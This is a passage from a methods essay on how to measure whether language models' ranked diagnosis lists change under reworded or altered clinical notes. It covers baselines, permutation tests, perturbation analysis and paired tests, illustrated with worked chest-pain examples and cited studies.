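Other recent studies repeat the question but score a single answer per run instead of a ranked list. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, models recommended treatment four times for each of 107 patients. The later recommendations differed from the first in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5 Pro read each hand X-ray five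 times. It was right every time in 46% of cases and wrong every time in 22%, so in about a third of cases, whether it was right depended on the run. A ranked list has more chances to change than a single answer. If each of five diagnoses had an independent 90% chance of staying the same, all five would stay the same 59% of the time.

Average accuracy can hide run-to-run variation. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* reports five runs of ChatGPT-4 with an identical prompt. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis in the top ten stayed between 69% and 72%, but compared with the first run, 63 individual ranks were better, 56 were worse and only 82 were the same.

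### The same-input baseline

To separate the two causes, a researcher runs the model many times on each version of the notes and compares every pair of lists. Pairs from the same version show how much lists vary when the input doesn't change. This is the same-input baseline. Pairs that combine the two versions contain the same variation plus any effect of the change. If W₁ is the mean similarity among the original version's lists, W₂ the mean among the altered version's lists and B the mean between versions, then

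effect of the change = (W₁ + W₂) / 2 − B

Suppose that four runs on the original chest-pain notes produce the original list three times and list C, which has panic attack in place of dissection, once. Four runs on the altered notes produce the original list once and list C three times. The two lists have a top-5 overlap of 0.80, so the means are:

| Comparison | Pairs | Identical pairs | Mean top-5 overlap |
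|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes with original notes | 6 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Altered notes with altered notes | 6 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Original notes with altered notes | 16 | 6 | 0.875 |

In the last row, an eighth of the list (0.125) differs. Of that, 0.10 also appears when the notes stay the same, so the effect of changing the notes is 0.025.

A permutation test shows whether chance alone could easily produce an effect this large. The researcher pools the eight lists, ignores which notes they came from, and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 ways, 34 give an effect of at least 0.025, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. Four runs per version therefore provide almost no evidence, even though dissection fell from three lists to one. With 20 runs per version and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.004. With three runs per version, it could never fall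 below 0.10, because six lists can be divided in only 20 ways and swapping the two groups gives the same effect.

Mean overlap also changes little when one diagnosis starts to appear more or less often. If dissection appears in a share a of runs on the original notes and b on the altered notes, and panic attack replaces it in all the others, the effect over a very large number of runs is 0.2 × (a − b)². A fall from 75% to 65% gives an effect of only 0.002, although dissection is missing from an extra one in ten lists. A researcher who cares about dissection should therefore compare a and b directly. This comparison also needs the baseline, because if dissection appears in 75% of runs on unchanged notes, a quarter of the lists that include it will be followed by a list that doesn't.

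Including W₂ in the formula helps show what kind of change occurred. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models analysed ten datasets five times under each condition. Results under an altered condition differed from one another as well as from the baseline results, so the alteration had not led the models to one coherent alternative analysis. With diagnosis lists, a low W₂ would likewise mean that the altered notes had made the model less consistent, while a high W₂ with a low B would mean that the model consistently produced a different list.

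Positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, so the paper averages their absolute values. However, random variation alone makes this average greater than zero.

The baseline and the test must use the same kind of comparison. Shyr and colleagues follow draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which distinguishes repeatability (agreement under the same conditions) from reproducibility (agreement under different, pre-specified conditions). For repeatability, they average the cosines between individual answers. For reproducibility, they average the embeddings of all 100 answers to each prompt, which cancels most of the random variation, and then take cosines between those averages. If individual answers had a mean cosine of 0.90 within each prompt and 0.85 between prompts, the averaged embeddings would have a cosine of about 0.94. Comparing that 0.94 with the 0.90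 baseline would make a real effect of the prompt look like an improvement in agreement.

Timing can also distort the comparison. Chiu and colleagues note that companies keep updating their chatbots. If a researcher ran all the original notes one week and all the altered notes the next, the effect of an update in between would look like an effect of the input. Alternating between original and altered notes avoids this.

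### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Identical inputs may give different lists even at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that finds identifying details in patients' notes, reports different results from repeated runs with identical inputs at temperature 0. The researchers attribute all the variation to the provider's computing infrastructure. This is plausible for the two setups that used Claude Sonnet. The third used Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects the temperature setting, so ordinary sampling may have contributed.

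Infrastructure can affect the output because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the list by reversing the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

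Perfectly repeatable output can still exaggerate the effect of a rewording. Suppose dissection has a 51% chance of taking fifth place on the list and panic attack has 49%, and a rewording reverses the two figures. At temperature 0, dissection would disappear from every list. At temperature 1, it would be missing from 51% of lists instead of 49%. Researchers should therefore test a model at the temperature its users will use.

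### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues' method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, applies the same logic to free text:

1. Run the model k times on the original input and k times on the altered one.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model.
3. Calculate the cosine for every pair of answers to the original input. These cosines form the null distribution, P₀, which shows the ordinary variation. Then calculate the cosine for every pair with one answer from each version, which gives P₁.
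4. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. The result, ω, is the effect size.
5. Pool the 2k answers, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate ω. Repeat this N times. The p-value is (1 + the number of repeats with an ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + N).

For step 4 they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

ω = ½ Σ P₀(x) log[P₀(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ P₁(x) log[P₁(x)/M(x)]

where M is the average of the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2 if they have no values in common.

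Step 5 shuffles answers rather than cosines because the cosines are not independent. With k = 20, there are 190 cosines in P₀ and 400 in P₁, but they come from only 40 answers, so one odd answer affects dozens of them. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier version of the method, which assumed that the similarity scores were interchangeable. The 2025 paper corrects this. A researcher can also replace the cosine with average overlap, soft overlap or any other symmetric similarity between lists.

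In one experiment, the researchers asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four others, including a comedian and a child, to alter them. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, as expected, but only two of the other four did. The effect sizes (ω) for the medical roles ranged from 0.20 to 0.25. An ω of 0.2 may therefore be only random variation, and a reader needs the values from the shuffled answers to interpret it.

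Whether an effect counts as significant depends heavily on the choices in steps 2 and 4. The doctor role had no significant effect with the default embedding model but did with each of three alternatives (p < 0.001). All four medical roles had significant effects with three of the six distance measures, and none did with the other three. The paper's summary table nevertheless describes the significance decisions as consistent across measures. The broad pattern was steadier, since the child role had a much larger effect than the doctor role with every embedding model.

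In a test of prompts from 100 to 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. Many case histories are longer than that, so a non-significant result on a full history is weak evidence of stability.

In a second experiment, researchers asked models for advice on preventing heart disease under British guidelines. They changed some patient details that should not affect the advice, such as the name, and others that should, such as cholesterol when the change moved the patient to another risk level. They then counted how often the test detected each kind of change. Phi-3 did best when they allowed 1% false detections, and Mistral-7B did best when they allowed 5%.

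### When a significant difference is small

With enough runs, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to matter. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 ranked lists from a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7. They compared the rank of the correct diagnosis between male and female patients, and between Black and white patients. The mean difference was 0.24 of a rank by sex (p = 0.004) and 0.08 by race (p = 0.02). These differences are equivalent to moving the diagnosis by one place in about a quarter of the lists for sex, and in about one list out of twelve for race.

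The researchers set the patient's sex or race without writing it in the notes. They recorded the model's internal activity on a sentence such as "The patient is Male" and inserted it while the model processed the case. Stating the sex in the text produced a similar trend. The study tested sex on one case and race on another. Both lists moved slightly, but these results don't show how often patients' lists would move in general or that sex matters three times as much as race.

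The design follows Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), who reported racial and gender bias in GPT-4's differential diagnoses. They also asked GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and 97% of these were women, compared with about 66% of real patients, a gap large enough to matter regardless of its p-value.

### Counting cases instead of runs

Ten runs on each of 50 cases produce 500 lists, but these lists describe only 50 patients. To estimate how a change affects patients in general, researchers resample by case. They draw 50 cases at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keep all of each case's runs together. They then calculate the mean effect. They repeat the draw and calculation thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Le Bronnec and Yokota resample by case when they compare two settings of a model.

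*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of models on psychiatric cases, repeats one evaluation five times and gives an interval of mean ± 2.78 × s/√5, where s is the standard deviation across the five runs. Because this interval is based only on repeated runs, it covers only the randomness of text generation, as the paper acknowledges. A different set of patients could produce a result well outside it.

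More runs per case soon stop helping. If the true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of σ, and a single comparison adds random variation with a standard deviation of τ, then for n cases with R comparisons each,

standard error of the mean effect = √[(σ² + τ²/R) / n]

With σ = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and 50 cases, increasing the comparisons per case from one to ten lowers the standard error from 0.032 to 0.017, but increasing them to 100 lowers it only to 0.014. Using 100 cases with ten comparisons each lowers it to 0.012.

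The baseline and the altered runs should also cover the same cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* excluded cases in which rewriting had changed the clinicians' verdict, then recalculated the baseline on the remaining cases. Otherwise, the difference between the baseline and the altered runs could have come from dropping the harder cases.

Estimating how often a rewording removes a cannot-miss diagnosis takes a far larger sample, because such losses are rare. If a rewording does this in 3 of 50 cases, the estimated rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. Resampling doesn't work well with so few losses. About 5% of the resamples would contain none of the three cases, so the interval would start at 0. If the study had found no losses, every resample would also show none. As a rule of thumb, zero losses in n cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 cases.

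Separating such a rate from the baseline is even harder. A study that ran each case once and used different cases for the two groups would need about 1,900 cases per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% loss rate from a 4% rate on unchanged notes. Using the same cases for both groups and running them repeatedly would reduce that number, but 50 cases would still be too few.

### Merging repeated lists

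Some researchers reduce run-to-run variation by merging several runs into one list before they compare versions of the input. Merging can also improve accuracy. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, taking the most common answer from ten runs raised Claude-4.5-Sonnet's accuracy from 49% to 55% but made no significant difference for Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-4o.

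Merging can hide variation that matters to users, most of whom see the list from a single run. Suppose dissection appears in 40% of runs, and the merged list keeps only diagnoses that appear in more than half. Dissection would appear in about 25% of lists merged from 11 runs and 2% of lists merged from 101. Two versions of the notes would then give merged lists that agree perfectly because both lack dissection, even though a doctor who ran the model once would have a 40% chance of seeing it. Merging can also exaggerate a change. If the share of runs with dissection fell from 55% to 45%, a merge of very many runs would go from nearly always including it to nearly always leaving it out.

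Variation between runs can be useful if every diagnosis that appears in any run is kept, because uncommon diagnoses are then not lost. Le Bronnec and Yokota studied five tasks, including differential diagnosis. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of useful results that repeated runs found together in 38 of 40 comparisons. In 25 of these, the average quality of a single run fell. For diagnosis, none of the five settings with the most precise single lists was among the five that found the most reference diagnoses over five runs. Telling the model to avoid repeating its earlier answers usually made the combined diagnosis list worse, by 8% on average. A hospital should therefore judge stability on single lists if it shows doctors the list from one run, and on merged lists only if its software merges them too.

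The share of reported instability that is noise remains unknown for current models. A study could estimate it as (1 − W) / (1 − B), where W is the average of W₁ and W₂. The ratio is 0.8 in the chest-pain example, and a value near 1 would mean that the input change added almost no instability. Le Bronnec and Yokota's experiment produced 20 lists for each of 302 cases under 24 settings, or about 145,000 lists. These are enough to calculate W but not B, because the experiment did not include altered versions of the cases. Running reworded versions under the same settings would allow B to be calculated. If the researchers published the individual lists, others could also calculate how often each dangerous diagnosis disappears with and without the rewording.

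## Deciding which input changes should alter the list

Suppose someone changes the chest-pain notes and the model returns list C, with panic attack in place of aortic dissection. List C gets the same stability scores whether the change was a rewording or a new scan result showing an intact aorta. If it was only a rewording, the model has dropped a cannot-miss diagnosis for no good reason. If it was the scan result, a doctor would have made the same revision, and a model that returned the original list would have failed to account for the scan.

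A same-input baseline can show that the new notes changed the list, but not whether they should have. Researchers have to decide whether each kind of input change should alter the list before they run the test.

### Three kinds of input change

| Kind of change | Example in the chest-pain notes | What the list should do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | "Dyspnoea" becomes "shortness of breath", a word contains a typing error, or the symptoms come in another order | Stay the same, apart from run-to-run variation |
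| Clinically informative | "No back pain" becomes "tearing back pain" | Move aortic dissection up |
| Clinically informative | Troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, goes from normal to high | Keep acute coronary syndrome first and move the harmless diagnoses down |
| Disputed | The patient's sex, age or ethnicity changes, or a calm patient sounds frightened | Depends on whom one asks |

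Lists B and D could also be correct responses to new information. Muscle strain is a better guess than costochondritis if the patient spent yesterday moving furniture. Stable angina fits if the patient has had the pain for months and only when climbing stairs.

Probability theory offers an exact definition of the first two groups. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more common the finding is in patients with a disease than in patients without it, and

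odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

A change to the notes preserves their meaning if it leaves the combined likelihood ratio the same for every diagnosis. Replacing "dyspnoea" with "shortness of breath" changes no ratio, and neither does moving a sentence, as long as the order of events in the illness stays clear. Adding a normal scan result can change a ratio substantially. Suppose dissection has a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a normal scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for dissection. The odds fall to 1 to 380, a probability of about 0.3%, so dissection should drop down the list or leave it.

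Nobody has measured these ratios for every finding and disease, so studies rely on rougher checks.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) replaces medical terms with synonyms from a program called BioSyn and checks the results with word embeddings and cosine similarity. This is a weak check because embeddings can miss a negation.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* uses textual entailment instead, which means asking whether one text must be true if another is. "He had a heart attack last year" entails "He has had a heart attack", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the second sentence leaves out the date. Two texts have the same meaning only if each entails the other. The check had four steps:

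1. GPT-4o mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions, using a different kind of rewording for each version.
2. Three entailment models compared every version with the original in both directions. A version passed if at least two models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more both ways and found no strong sign of contradiction. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed.
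3. GPT-5.2 and a medical language model looked for changes in the diagnosis, symptoms, drugs or results, and rejected 23 versions.
4. A clinician independently reviewed the 1,776 versions, then looked again at the 23 rejections and reinstated eight. This left 1,761.

The clinician accepted 99% of the versions that had passed the entailment check, which suggests that few altered questions got through. But the clinician didn't review the 224 versions that failed the check. If some of those kept the original meaning in very different wording, the surviving set may be easier for the models than real notes would be.

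The researchers then calculated three measures:

- Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer.
- Worst-case instability is the share of questions for which the answer is right in at least one version and wrong in at least one other.
- Confidence variation is the average change in the probability of the chosen answer.

The study tested 16 small open models on questions from DiagnosisQA and MedQA. In the table, "changed" is the first measure and "switched" is the second. Italics mark the models with extra medical training.

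| Model | DiagnosisQA: accuracy | Changed | Switched | MedQA: accuracy | Changed | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 13% | 25% | 29% | 11% | 15% |
| *MedQwen2.5-1.5B* | 42% | 14% | 26% | 29% | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64% | 13% | 30% | 40% | 17% | 36% |
| *MedQwen2.5-3B* | 64% | 13% | 30% | 40% | 17% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 77% | 8% | 25% | 54% | 13% | 33% |
| *MedLLaMA-3.2-3B* | 75% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 15% | 32% |
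| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 11% | 30% | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| *MedQwen2.5-7B* | 79% | 10% | 30% | 52% | 13% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 16% | 28% | 38% | 15% | 27% |
| *BioMistral-7B* | 51% | 14% | 34% | 36% | 14% | 28% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 80% | 7% | 20% | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| *Meditron3-8B* | 80% | 9% | 21% | 59% | 16% | 30% |
| *MedLLaMA3-8B* | 69% | 9% | 24% | 51% | 16% | 29% |
| *MediChat-LLaMA3-8B* | 59% | 11% | 23% | 44% | 16% | 27% |
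| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 10% | 28% | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| *Qwen3-8B-Biomedical* | 77% | 9% | 18% | 72% | 15% | 37% |

A rewording changed the answer 7% to 17% of the time, but 15% to 37% of questions had at least one switch between right and wrong. Medical training didn't consistently reduce these changes. Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language caused the most changes, while abbreviations and the passive voice caused fewer. Confidence varied by only 0.04 to 0.09 on average and was only weakly related to how often the answers changed.

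The lowest worst-case instability in the table, 15%, is misleading. Qwen2.5-1.5B had this score on MedQA, where it answered only 29% of the questions correctly and guessing among five options would get 20%. The measure doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another as instability, so a weak model can look stable.

The team also compressed the models to save memory, which accounts for some of the instability. At full precision, LLaMA-3.1-8B switched answers on 12% of the DiagnosisQA questions instead of 20%. Full precision made less difference to most of the other models, and Qwen2.5-7B became less stable on MedQA. All 16 models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about those systems.

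Checking that an edit should leave the list unchanged is harder when the edit adds text, because the researcher must also show that the addition is irrelevant. In *Understanding the Limitations of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, clinicians validated three kinds of edit to MedQA questions: irrelevant medical details, clinical writing styles and standard abbreviations. Accuracy fell by up to 9.4% across nine models, and the irrelevant details reduced it the most.

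### Using clinicians' decisions as the check

Another way to check an edit is to see whether it changes doctors' decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient's language more colourful or less certain. Three doctors read each version and decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. No doctor saw two versions of the same case.

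Some edits might have accidentally changed the clinical facts, so the researchers repeated their analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of edit.

| | Overall | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
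| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

(DeepSeek's row appears to contain an error. The overall figure in every other row is the average of the three decisions, but DeepSeek's three figures average −10.9.)

The doctors look steady partly because the analysis excludes every case in which their majority changed its mind, so this table alone doesn't show that doctors are more stable than models. The models' losses are harder to dismiss, because they occurred on cases where an independent panel saw no reason to decide differently, and two of the five models lost more than ten points.

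A majority vote of three doctors is also a noisy standard. If each doctor has a 60% chance of answering yes, two panels will reach different verdicts on identical text 46% of the time, compared with 5% if each has a 90% chance. The filter therefore keeps mostly clear-cut cases and removes many unclear ones in which the edit had no effect.

The paper acknowledges that the same yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. This matters more for diagnosis lists than for triage. A patient whose chest pain spreads to the back and one whose pain worsens with each breath both need a visit and tests, but aortic dissection should rank higher for the first patient and pulmonary embolism should rank higher for the second.

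Clinicians can also react to changes that researchers expect to be harmless, as an earlier dataset from the same research group shows. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models made the same three decisions on 800 texts. Some texts had the gender or tone changed. Others presented a case as a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, or as a summary of that conversation. When the format changed, the students changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did. With summaries, the students advised managing at home over 30% more often.

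The students may have been right to change their recommendations more than the models did. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so the text left out any finding the doctor didn't ask about. If the missing findings were important, the models' steadier recommendations reflect a failure to detect the loss. The researchers suggest two explanations, lost information and the students' difficulty with machine-written text, but the data don't distinguish between them.

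Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that models are more sensitive than humans to gender and tone. Their evidence is mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the altered one. One-sided answers lower the maximum possible score. A model that recommends managing at home for 5% of patients can score at most 0.29 bits, even if it never changes a decision, whereas a student who recommends it for half can score 1 bit. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, so their low scores are weak evidence of sensitivity. The accuracy losses in *Sense and Sensitivity* support the conclusion better.

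### Typing errors, missing words and reordered findings

Evidence on everyday errors is more reassuring. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, at three levels of severity. Performance improved, or fell by less than 5%, in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task, error and measure, and fell by more than half in 15.

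Deleting words did the most harm, as one should expect, because a deletion can remove a clinical fact. In one of the study's examples, the deletion removes "icterus", the medical term for jaundice, from a question about a patient's eyes. A model that changes its answer after such a deletion may be responding correctly. The masking and negation edits in Vijayaraj's LAPD raise the same problem.

Individual answers may also have changed in the 151 stable results, because Joshi compares average scores, and an average stays the same if improvements and declines cancel out. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a sentence, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about notes, so the study can't show whether typing errors change a diagnosis list.

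Reordering has a larger reported effect. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,050 published cases to nine models one observation at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models marked the earliest point where the evidence ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. Shuffling the observations that came before that point changed the final outcome 29% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

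Much of the change in a model's answers after the observations are shuffled may come from different evidence rather than sensitivity to order. A model that commits to an answer after five observations will have received a different five after the shuffle, so a different answer may be justified. Qwen3-8B committed before the marked point in 99% of cases.

It is fairer to compare only runs that reached the marked point in both orders, because by then the model had seen the same facts. The probabilities it gave the ten diagnoses were then nearly the same, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.009 and 0.044, but the final outcomes often differed. If the ten diagnoses were ranked by probability, most lists would probably change little, although diagnoses with nearly equal probabilities could swap places. The order of the facts seems to affect when a model commits to a diagnosis more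 than it affects which diseases the model considers likely.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether models respond too much to new evidence. In 318 cases, they inserted a weak or a strong version of a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Part of that response is reasonable, since a finding that favours a disease should raise it on the list while the diagnosis is still open. But the models also shifted towards the wrong diagnosis after the marked point, which is harder to defend because the earlier evidence had supposedly excluded that disease.

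A simpler test added either a repeat of an earlier finding or clinically irrelevant text to the input. Neither gives the model new clinical information, yet its next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Some of these differences could be run-to-run variation.

### Applying these tests to ranked lists

These studies score one answer, one triage decision or one classification. Adapting them to lists means replacing the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with a measure of how much the list changed. For n rewordings,

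list sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ [1 − similarity(original list, list after rewording i)]

Suppose ten rewordings of the chest-pain notes produce the original list eight times, list B once and list C once. The list sensitivity is 0.04 if similarity is measured by top-5 overlap, 0.20 if any difference counts as a change, and 0.10 if only the loss of a cannot-miss diagnosis counts. C scores worse than B only on the last measure.

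The procedure must change too. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* reads the probability of each answer letter directly from the model, so it needs no repeated runs. A ranked list can't be read this way, so the researcher has to sample several lists for each version of the input and subtract the same-input baseline.

For each edit, clinicians should also say which diagnoses, if any, ought to enter, leave or move within the list. Asking whether the patient should see a doctor is too coarse to show how the list should change.

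### Dividing by the size of the input change

It may seem fairer to allow a bigger change in the list after a bigger change in the notes. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, do this for image search, where a model called CLIP ranks video frames by how well they match a written query. They define instability as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the results before and after an edit, and then calculate

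brittleness = log(instability × average distance between different queries / distance between the original and edited query)

Both distances are cosine distances between embeddings. Paraphrases and dropped words changed the rankings most, but changes to punctuation or capital letters had the highest brittleness because they barely moved the query's embedding. This is a useful warning for image search, since a full stop shouldn't affect the results.

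A small edit to a clinical note can reverse a finding. Suppose one edit changes "the pain does not ease with rest" to "the pain eases with rest", and another rewrites the whole note without changing a fact. Both times the model returns list D, with stable angina in place of acute coronary syndrome. List D has an average overlap of 0.54, so the instability is 0.46. Suppose also that the first edit moves the embedding by 0.02, the second moves it by 0.20, and different notes are 0.5 apart on average (all invented figures). The brittleness is then 2.4 for the first edit and 0.1 for the second. The model therefore appears far more brittle when it responds to a relevant finding than when it loses its top diagnosis because of a change in style.

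Text distance is therefore a poor proxy for clinical distance. Counting edited words would fail in the same way, because the first edit changes three words and the second changes nearly all of them. Vijayaraj's results with edited notes also suggest this.

A perfect measure of clinical distance wouldn't rescue the division either. The clinical distance of a true rewording is zero, and dividing by zero is impossible. It makes more sense to subtract:

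excess change = observed change in the list − change that clinicians expect

After a rewording, the list should not change, so any change beyond the baseline is excess. After an informative edit, a negative result means the model responded too little. This measure can still mislead, because a model could change the wrong diagnosis by the right amount, such as by dropping pulmonary embolism after a scan that excludes dissection.

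### A paired test

A better test uses two sets of edits to the same cases and demands stability on one and a specific change on the other:

1. Clinicians prepare several rewordings of each case and at least one informative edit. They write down in advance which diagnosis should enter, leave or move after the informative edit.
2. They add a control edit that is as long as the informative one but clinically irrelevant, so that a model can't pass by reacting to any new sentence.
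3. The researcher runs the model repeatedly on every version, including the original.
4. The researcher counts how often the expected change occurs after each kind of edit.

The result is

discrimination = share of lists with the expected change after the informative edit − share with the same change after the rewordings and control

Dissection should leave the list after a scan shows an intact aorta, but not after edits that should leave the list unchanged. Discrimination is the rate at which a model drops dissection after the scan minus the rate after the other edits. A model that drops it from 90% of lists after the scan and 5% after the other edits scores 0.85. A model that always returns the same five diagnoses never drops dissection, so it scores 0, as does a model that drops it at random from half of its lists. Stability measures alone would rank the model with the fixed list first.

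The two shares should appear next to the difference. A model that drops dissection 100% of the time after the scan and 30% of the time after a rewording has a discrimination of 0.70, which looks respectable, but the drops after rewording remove a cannot-miss diagnosis for no clinical reason. The informative edits should also include some that make a dangerous disease more likely. Otherwise, a model that readily drops diagnoses but seldom adds them could score well.

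The cases from Feng and colleagues could supply some input changes that should alter the list. The observation marked in each case excludes the last alternative diagnosis, so a list written just before it should still include that alternative, and a list written just after should rank it lower. Language models chose these points, so clinicians would need to confirm them first.

### What would settle the disputed changes

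Age is the easiest of the disputed characteristics to decide on. Few doctors would object if a 70-year-old with chest pain got a different list from a 20-year-old, so the disagreement is mostly about how different the lists should be.

A patient's sex can also be informative, but the size of the change it causes in the list matters. About two-thirds of patients with rheumatoid arthritis are women. If men and women seek care equally often, this justifies giving a woman roughly twice a man's odds of having the disease. Among the patients with the disease that GPT-4 invented for Zack and colleagues, the share of women would imply that a woman's odds are 32 times a man's. Requiring identical lists for men and women would prevent both adjustments, although the first is justified.

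Disease rates from hospital records aren't enough on their own to decide whether a change in a patient's sex or ethnicity should alter the list. If doctors order fewer scans for women with chest pain, they will find fewer pulmonary embolisms in women, and the records will make the disease look rarer in women than it is. Studies that give the same tests to everyone with the same symptoms would provide better evidence. They would show how much sex and ethnicity change the probability of each disease once the other findings are known.

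Tone mixes style and content. An exclamation such as "wow" adds nothing to the medical facts, but "I think I maybe fainted" is weaker evidence of fainting than "I fainted", and fear can be a symptom of a panic attack. Researchers could separate style from content by keeping hedges out of sentences that report symptoms. They could also check in real consultations whether patients who hedge about a symptom are less likely to have the disease it suggests.

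Where no such data exist, clinicians' own lists are the best available reference, but three readers per version are too few. The students in *The MedPerturb Dataset* agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two doctors' lists for the same patient will differ, so clinicians need a same-input baseline, as models do.

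Data alone can't settle whether a change in ethnicity should alter the list. A disease may be more common in one group because of poverty or poor access to care, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to let a model use ethnicity as a stand-in for those causes, even if using it improved the model's predictions. Until clinicians and patients agree on such cases, a study can report how far each disputed change moves each cannot-miss diagnosis on the list and leave the result out of both halves of the paired test.

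## Whether a more stable list is a safer one

A program that printed the original chest-pain list for every patient, without reading the notes, would suggest acute coronary syndrome for a child with earache. Yet its top-5 overlap would be 1 after any rewording, it would never drop a cannot-miss diagnosis, and its list would not vary from run to run.

The paired test would give this program a score of 0, but clinicians have to prepare informative edits for that test. Many stability studies use only edits that should not change the answer, and in those studies no real model could score higher than the program.

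### Consistently wrong answers

Some models give consistent answers that are often wrong. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five small models on 200 questions from each of three medical datasets, phrasing each question five ways. A model's consistency on a question is the share of its five answers that match its most common answer. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency, 0.85 to 0.89 across the datasets, and the lowest accuracy, 33% to 44%. On 77 of the 200 licensing-exam questions, it gave the same wrong answer to all five phrasings. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.77 to 0.81, but answered 49% to 65% of questions correctly.

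Meditron-7B, a medical model not trained to follow instructions, is even closer to the program that never reads the notes. On one dataset, 99% of its replies contained no valid answer. Hariprasad included such replies in the consistency scores, so by the study's formula Meditron-7B should score at least 0.99 on that dataset.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they were choosing among fixed options. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was asked to produce something with a given property and then, in a separate request, to judge what it had produced. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. Models whose judgments more often matched their own output also repeated more of the mistakes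 in a physician-validated collection of clinical errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.

This is a correlation across ten models, several of them from the same company. Agreement between writing and checking also differs from a list's stability after a rewording. Still, the result is a reason not to pick a model for its consistency and assume it will also be reliable.

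### Comparing lists with each other and with a reference

Stability measures compare two lists with each other, but judging safety requires comparing each list with a reference set of diagnoses that it should contain.

Suppose the model returns list C, which lacks aortic dissection, for the notes as the doctor wrote them, and returns the original list after the notes are reworded. The top-5 overlap is still 0.80, but this time the rewording has added a cannot-miss diagnosis. Even harm-weighted loss would reflect only the disappearance of panic attack, because it counts only diagnoses lost from the first list.

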